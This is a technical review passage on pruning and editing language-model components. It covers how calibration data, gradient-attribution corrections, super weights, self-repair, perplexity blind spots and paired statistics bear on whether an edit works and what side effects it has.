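Compression methods use samples of general text, called calibration data, to decide which weights to keep. These samples have the same role as reference examples, but researchers have varied them more systematically. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B with different numbers of samples. The table gives the resulting perplexity for Wanda and for SparseGPT, an older method that also adjusts the remaining weights.

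| Samples | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.46 | 10.22 |
| 16 | 7.27 | 7.61 |
| 128 | 7.26 | 7.26 |
| 2,048 | 7.26 | 7.20 |

Wanda needs so few samples partly because it only estimates the size of each activation. The samples are also long, so each one provides far more activations than a short prompt. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) notes that the usual 128 samples contain 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 in total.

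Other papers also found that returns diminish quickly. In *SparseLLM* (2024), perplexity fell fastest between 8 and 32 samples, and the paper recommends 32 to 64. *LaCo* (2024), which merges whole layers, got similar results with 5 to 200 samples. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that more samples sometimes made the pruned model worse. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), average accuracy stayed between 45.7% and 46.7% with 128 to 2,048 samples per dataset, but the smaller sets needed more rounds of optimisation.

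The kind of text can matter much more than the amount. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 text sources, using 128 samples from each. The table shows what percentage of its original scores Llama-3.1-8B kept after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights.

| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
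| Web pages (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal parts of four kinds of text | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Calibrating on web pages, the usual default, destroyed almost all coding ability. The choice of text hardly affected common-sense scores, which is how Xu and colleagues explain earlier reports of modest differences. The mixture of text types did best overall with only 32 samples of each, and it also led on benchmarks unrelated to the calibration texts.

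The choice of reference set matters more when the edit is larger. Averaged over the four abilities, the mixture beat web pages by 4.6 points when SparseGPT removed 30% of the weights and by 18.8 points when it removed 60%. With Wanda, however, the best and worst sets differed by only 4.4 points at 60%. A correction that removes a few hundred neurons should therefore depend less on its reference set, but this is not a safe assumption for edits as large as that of Ma and colleagues, who removed 5% or more of neurons.

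The choice of calibration text also affects some tasks more than others. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that performance on sentiment classification and question answering varied a lot with the source of the text, while performance on judging whether two sentences mean the same varied little. The format of the samples matters too. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that filling each sample with more question-and-answer pairs generally improved the pruned model.

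An owner with no suitable texts can have the model write them. Xu and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B for samples of all four kinds, then selected a varied set of suitable difficulty. Pruning with these samples kept 57.1% of the model's abilities on average, compared with 58.8% for the real mixture and 40.0% for web pages. Generated text may contain the fault being corrected, so it is safer to use as reference data than as a test.

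### Correcting gradient scores with a few exact measurements

More examples reduce sampling error, but they do not remove the error of a gradient approximation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, reduce this second error without measuring every component. The exact method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures the change Δ in the output. Attribution patching estimates this change from a gradient as g. The error is

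e = Δ − g

On any one prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. The Guided-AP method therefore measures a varied sample of components exactly and adds the median of their errors to the estimates for the rest. If five measured errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3, the median is 0.2, and an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.7. The mean error would be 0.76 because of the one extreme value.

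Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer, using 64 for the varied sample and 192 to check the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three simple language tasks, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the error fell by 14% to 18%. The sample has to be varied, since taking the median error from the largest components instead made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

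For pruning, the benefit may be small. Both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so an edit that removes only those neurons would be nearly the same with either. The correction matters more for components near the cut-off. The experiments exchanged activations between similar prompts. Setting a neuron to zero can be a larger change, so gradients may be less accurate for it.

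A second version reuses errors across prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 groups of calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On questions about facts, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On another task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models, probably because the measurements favoured heads with large estimates and so did not represent the head's usual error. Where the correction helped, it saved more work than the measurements required only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. Someone with twenty examples of a fault would do better to measure their best candidates exactly.

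### One example per behaviour

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test of learning from little data. The editing method gets one simple statement for each desired change, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model must then give the right name a probability of at least 20% in natural paragraphs that lead up to it. Other datasets cover company heads, stereotypes, pronouns for people in various jobs, recent events and rare verbs. The edit may raise the model's loss on general text by at most a fixed fraction, 0.001% in the strictest version.

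Each dataset contains between 20 and 1,000 behaviours, so the editor learns from many examples in total. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, training small added matrices (LoRA) worked better than training all weights or using MEMIT. None of these methods meaningfully improved performance on stereotypes or recent events.

MEMIT did badly partly because it needs the words that name the subject to be marked in each sentence. When Hewitt and colleagues marked them, its gain on capitals in the largest model rose from 2.7 to 21.0 percentage points, and its gain on pronouns from 7.3 to 32.2. It still failed on stereotypes and rare verbs. A few extra labels on the same examples can therefore help more than additional examples, if the fault has the form the method is designed to correct.

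The best results came from a different kind of model called a Backpack, in which each word has several "sense vectors" and a weighted sum of them determines the next word. For each example, the method trains only about ten of the 800,000 vectors, chosen because they have much more weight in that example than in ordinary text, a contrast like Dₖ. The table shows the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, for a Backpack with 170 million weights.

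| Allowed rise in loss | All weights trained | LoRA | Selected sense vectors trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Localisation helped most when the model had to stay almost unchanged, but the gains were uneven. Under the middle limit on change, success rose by 15.1 points on rare verbs and only 0.6 on company heads. Ordinary transformers have no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues edited the small model and added the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-J's predictions at run time. Under the strictest limit, this gained 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the better way of training GPT-J itself. Under the loosest, training all of GPT-J's weights gained more, 11.5 points against 8.3.

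All the successful methods, including MEMIT, used gradient descent and needed a lot of tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tried 10 to 25 random combinations of settings for each task, model and method, and found the results highly sensitive to choices such as the learning rate. They picked the best combination using a second set of behaviours, which was as large as the final test set and had its own evaluation texts. A model owner with only one example of a failure would have to guess the settings or borrow them from someone else's model.

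## Side effects on other abilities

A correction can stop the unwanted behaviour and still damage abilities that the examples did not cover. One edited model agreed that London is the capital of France, and another became much worse at arithmetic. Research on the causes comes mostly from compression, where researchers usually remove 10% to 70% of a model's heads, neurons or layers. Many of the corrections described so far change less than 1%, so they should do much less damage than compression does. However, even a small edit can ruin a model if it changes one of a few indispensable weights.

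### Neurons with several functions

A neuron that contributes to the unwanted behaviour often also contributes to other behaviour, and removing it harms both. Subtracting reference scores from target scores is meant to avoid selecting such neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* tested how well this works for mathematical reasoning in small models. It ranked neurons once by their importance for reasoning text and once by that importance minus their importance for comparable text without reasoning. The table shows how much the loss on reasoning text rose when the top neurons from each ranking were removed.

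| Neurons removed | Ranked by reasoning alone | Ranked by the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.47 |

Removing random neurons raised the loss by at most 0.085, so both rankings identified neurons that matter. But the ranking that used subtraction always selected less important ones, because it excluded neurons that are also used for other text. Reasoning evidently relies heavily on these general neurons, so anyone trying to remove it would have to leave much of it in place or harm the model's performance on ordinary text. Narrower behaviours may be easier to separate.

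### Inputs outside the usual range

Removing a component also changes the input to later layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied this in GPT-2 in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, using a task that Fu and colleagues also used. The model is given an unfinished sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", and it has to add "Mary". Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that perform this task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka left all 26 intact and pruned 30% of the feed-forward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights.

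Pruning reduced the model's accuracy at choosing between two names from 94.8% to 17.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the pruned model systematically chose the wrong name. One of the attention heads that normally copy the right name now directed 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The heads still copied names, but the altered residual stream led them to the wrong one. When the researchers instead pruned half of the attention heads by size, much of the mechanism itself disappeared and accuracy was 45.7%, close to guessing.

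The explanation for the wrong names is less certain than the result. The paper attributes them to the loss of the largest neurons, but it describes a method that removes the smallest ones. Randomly pruning 30% of the neurons also lowered accuracy below chance, to 35.6%. The experiment covers one small model with one random seed.

Zero ablation can disturb later calculations in a simpler way. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers this number to S′ and amplifies everything that remains. If the head adds d to the logit of the correct token, and no other component reacts, removing it changes that logit by

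change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d

Suppose the logit is 10, d is 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.2 − 0.306 = −0.106, about a third of the 0.3 that the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scaling, S, for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. S fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated text. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token. Pruning a component has the same effect as zeroing its output, so these distortions remain in the finished model. Adding the removed component's average output to a bias in the same layer, if the model has one, could reduce them.

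### Compensation by other components

Other components can take over from a missing one while the model runs, without retraining, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the original answer.

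In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less when the layer that promoted it was missing. In the middle of the model, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had contributed 2 would lower the final logit by only about 0.6. This model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

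Removing a component can leave the output unchanged for two reasons. A backup that was inactive before the removal may have started contributing. Or a later component may always have subtracted the removed component's contribution, so that it never affected the output. McGrath and colleagues call the second case erasure. Measuring only the output cannot distinguish the two cases.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They measured it as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change expected from removing the head alone. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts have restored −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. The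 change in scaling accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair.

Layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Measuring what a component adds to the stream can therefore overestimate how much of it reaches the output.

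These reactions make the effect of an edit hard to predict from scores for single components. Removing one head may barely change the unwanted behaviour because another head replaces it. Removing both may do much more damage than testing each one separately suggested, as happened when Liu and colleagues removed neurons to reduce sycophancy. The complete edit therefore needs to be tested as a whole.

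### A few indispensable weights

Some models depend on a single weight for almost everything they do. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one such weight from Llama-7B and, separately, 7,000 other unusually large weights. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Version | Accuracy, % | Perplexity |
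|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14 | 1,211.11 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.09 | 720.57 |

The super weight multiplies an already large activation in an early feed-forward block and produces an enormous one, which stays in the residual stream at the same strength through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model gives far more probability to punctuation and to words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the activation recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

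One prompt is enough to find such a weight. In the last step of a feed-forward block, output j is the sum

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ × xₖ

If one xₖ and one Wⱼₖ are both extremely large, their product dominates yⱼ. The user records the largest input and the largest output of this step in every layer. The positions of the two values give k and j in a layer where both spike. In Llama-7B, the input spike is at position 7,003 and the output spike is at 3,968, which identifies one weight. The user then removes that weight and repeats the search until the spikes have mostly disappeared. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model. In the two chat models they checked, the super weights stayed in the same positions after instruction training.

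Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the super weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no effect. Those models may still have super weights elsewhere, because Yu and colleagues had found that the super weight need not be the largest. The test therefore cannot show that the phenomenon is not universal, which is what the paper concludes.

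Larger components, such as neurons and experts, can be just as critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disrupting three neurons made a model with 72 billion weights collapse, and that the 21 models tested failed suddenly rather than gradually. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts made it produce repetitive, uninformative text.

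The risk differs between models. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing one channel, a single position in the activation vectors, made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly. Removing the strongest channel from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems. An owner should therefore search the specific model they want to edit for critical components and exempt them from the edit. Many importance scores could otherwise select a super weight, because it matters on the target examples as well as on all other text.

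### Damage that perplexity misses

Perplexity can hide damage that affects only a small share of the test text, such as harmless text about minorities. It is also measured on text the model didn't write, so the model never has to continue its own output, and a fault that builds up over a long answer hardly affects the result.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that scores computed from a model's final answer can be a poor guide to which attention heads matter. Models that reason step by step usually state the answer in their reasoning, so predicting the final answer afterwards is trivial and almost every head scores close to zero. The paper removed about 12% or 13% of the heads from two models with 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when the heads were chosen by final-answer scores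 than when they were chosen by scores from the reasoning text.

According to the abstract, perplexity barely changed, but the detailed results are more mixed. In one of these two models, the loss on reasoning text was 3.18 higher with the worse choice of heads. That makes perplexity about 24 times as high, so perplexity clearly showed the difference. The two measures disagreed in a 7-billion-weight model, where the choice that gave 20.5 points less accuracy also gave slightly better perplexity. That accuracy difference comes from three runs, and its 95% confidence interval is −7.4 to 38.4 points. Perplexity may well rank pruned reasoning models wrongly, but this experiment only suggests it.

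Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a clearer case of perplexity ranking two models in the wrong order. The GPT-2 model that preferred the wrong name had a perplexity of 74.6 on children's stories, compared with 140.1 for a version with 30% of its heads removed at random, yet the second version chose the right name twice as often. Perplexity did show that both models were badly damaged, since the original model scored 11.5.

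*FOCUS & RePAIR*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that pruning can make models repeat themselves more even when perplexity and task accuracy hardly change. It distinguishes the risk of entering a loop from the chance of leaving it. If pruning lowers the chance of leaving after each repetition from 10% to 2%, the average loop grows from ten repetitions to fifty. Ordinary test texts contain few such loops, so this change would barely affect perplexity. The paper proposes forms of fine-tuning as remedies and tests them on Llama-family models.

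Multiple-choice tests can hide a similar failure. After Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet it still correctly answered 60.5% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test, down from 73.3%. On this test, a model only has to rate the correct answer as the most likely of the four given, which it can often do even if it can no longer write a sentence.

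### Weights, neurons, heads or whole layers

A network loses less of its other behaviour when smaller units are removed, but it is harder to measure what each unit does. The table uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the small reasoning models from the perplexity experiment.

| Unit | Number in this model | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 1.5 billion | smallest possible edit | a few weights are indispensable |
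| Feed-forward neuron | 250,880 | fairly small edit, no extra code needed | most single effects are too small to measure |
| Attention head | 336 | few enough to remove one at a time | other heads may compensate |
| Layer | 28 | makes the model smaller and faster | all functions of the layer disappear |

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* measured how small a group of neurons can be before its importance score becomes unreliable. It ranked groups separately on each half of the examples. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The median effect of a single neuron was about a quarter of the error that rounding introduces.

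The effects of removing neurons one at a time also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. In 45 of 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group made the model worse at reasoning, but the individual effects summed to an improvement in all 50. The paper concludes that individual effects cancel. Since these effects are smaller than the rounding error, a slight measurement bias could also explain why all 50 sums showed an improvement. The finding concerns typical neurons and does not rule out a few exceptional ones, which are the ones a correction looks for.

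Whether removing heads or neurons does more damage depends partly on how researchers choose them. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% by size, perplexity was 23.4 for heads and 74.6 for neurons. When they chose at random, it was 140.1 for heads and 102.1 for neurons. Removing the same percentage of each also removes different numbers of weights, because GPT-2's feed-forward blocks contain about twice as many weights as its attention blocks. Which type matters more also depended on the task. Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability more selectively through neurons, while Bair and colleagues weakened arithmetic by changing five heads. It therefore makes sense to try both types and compare them at the same level of general damage.

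Removing whole layers is usually too coarse a correction. In *PIP* (2025), a compression paper, removing 12.5% of OPT-6.7B, equivalent to four of its 32 layers, raised perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6, and removing 31.2% raised it to 35.3. Models can recover from larger cuts with training. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers and then trained the shortened models to represent texts as vectors for tasks such as search. Performance fell little with 30% to 50% of layers removed, but this isn't evidence about models that must keep writing text without further training.

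### Removals that improve a skill

Removing heads can also make a model better at some tasks. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for up to three heads whose removal improves a chosen skill. They removed each head in turn and measured accuracy on a discovery set. They then tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three heads from the ten best candidates, chose one combination, and tested it on new questions.

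Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks. The table shows some of the results in percentages.

| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40 | 83.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 68.00 | 74.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.50 | 90.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Writing code | 47.80 | 53.00 |
| SmolLM3 | Writing code | 50.40 | 52.00 |

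SmolLM3 answered 131 more of 1,000 new arithmetic questions correctly, a gain much too large to be chance. It solved only eight more of 500 coding problems, which could easily be luck. All twelve results are positive, which is better evidence than most of the individual gains.

Nguyen and colleagues give a possible reason in a simplified model with three attention heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input U, which is always 1 or −1. Task A requires it to ignore U, while task B requires it to multiply U by a constant, here 2. If both tasks count equally, the best compromise is to multiply by 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. They prove that gradient descent from small starting weights can place this shared feature in one head. Removing that head lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises it on task B from 1 to 4. The total error doubles, but testing only task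 A would show an improvement.

They do not claim that this explains the gains in real language models, but it is a reason to test other skills before accepting such an edit. If the owner needs a model only for arithmetic, better arithmetic may be worth some loss of other skills.

### An adequate test

An adequate test for side effects uses new examples, as Nguyen and colleagues' test did. The network's owner should also decide before testing how large a drop in performance they would accept, because a long list of benchmarks will usually include some that happen to show little or no drop.

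One or two random controls are not enough. A preliminary experiment in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* separately removed three random early heads from a model with 7 billion weights. Removing one lowered mathematics accuracy by 45.4 points, removing another lowered it by 1.2, and removing the third raised it by 1.8. The paper recommends 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers. If the chosen edit is no better than a random one, it still has a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating all N controls, which is 25% with three controls and 5% with nineteen.

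Tests of the edited model should also include free writing, with some long answers, and count repeated passages and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. When attention heads chosen by final-answer scores were removed from the small reasoning models, only 56% to 64% of their responses still had a usable format, so part of their apparent loss in reasoning was a failure to present an answer.

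The model's owner should test several abilities, especially those that similar edits have damaged before, such as arithmetic, recalling rare facts or accepting a user's valid correction. The owner should also repeat the safety tests after every edit and after any later training. Faumi and Sumanathilaka cite research suggesting that pruning may damage safety-related components more than others. Many small fact edits can also add up to damage that isn't noticeable after any single edit.

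Small changes in benchmark scores need careful statistics. Suppose a model answers 37.2% of the 1,172 questions in ARC-Challenge, a harder school science test, and an edit lowers the score by 0.77 points, or nine questions. The standard error of the original score is

√(0.372 × 0.628 / 1,172) = 0.014

or 1.4 points. If the two versions had answered different sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of about 2 points. A fall of 0.77 points alone therefore shows little.

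Both versions normally answer the same questions, however, so the owner can compare their answers one by one. Most questions are equally hard for both and say nothing about the edit. Only the changed answers matter. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and n the number of questions. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

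√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table shows three ways to have a net loss of nine correct answers. The last column gives the probability of a net change at least this large, in either direction, if each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Standard error, points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.4% |
| 19 | 10 | 0.46 | 14% |
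| 59 | 50 | 0.89 | 44% |

In the first case, the edit almost certainly did some damage, although the score fell by less than one point. In the last case, the fall could easily be chance, but the edit changed 109 answers, so it altered the model much more than one would guess from the score. The 95% interval here runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 1 point. If the owner had decided to accept a loss of at most 1 point, they could not approve the edit based on this test and would need more questions.

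Pairing removes the noise from the choice of questions for one edit, but it does not show how reliable the method is, because the method can select different components when given different examples. In the reasoning experiments, the accuracy difference between the two ways of choosing heads had a standard deviation across runs of 5.9 to 10.4 points in the smaller models and 17.5 to 20.5 in the larger ones. An owner who will use only one edited model can test that model thoroughly, but a researcher who recommends a method should repeat the whole procedure with several sets of examples.
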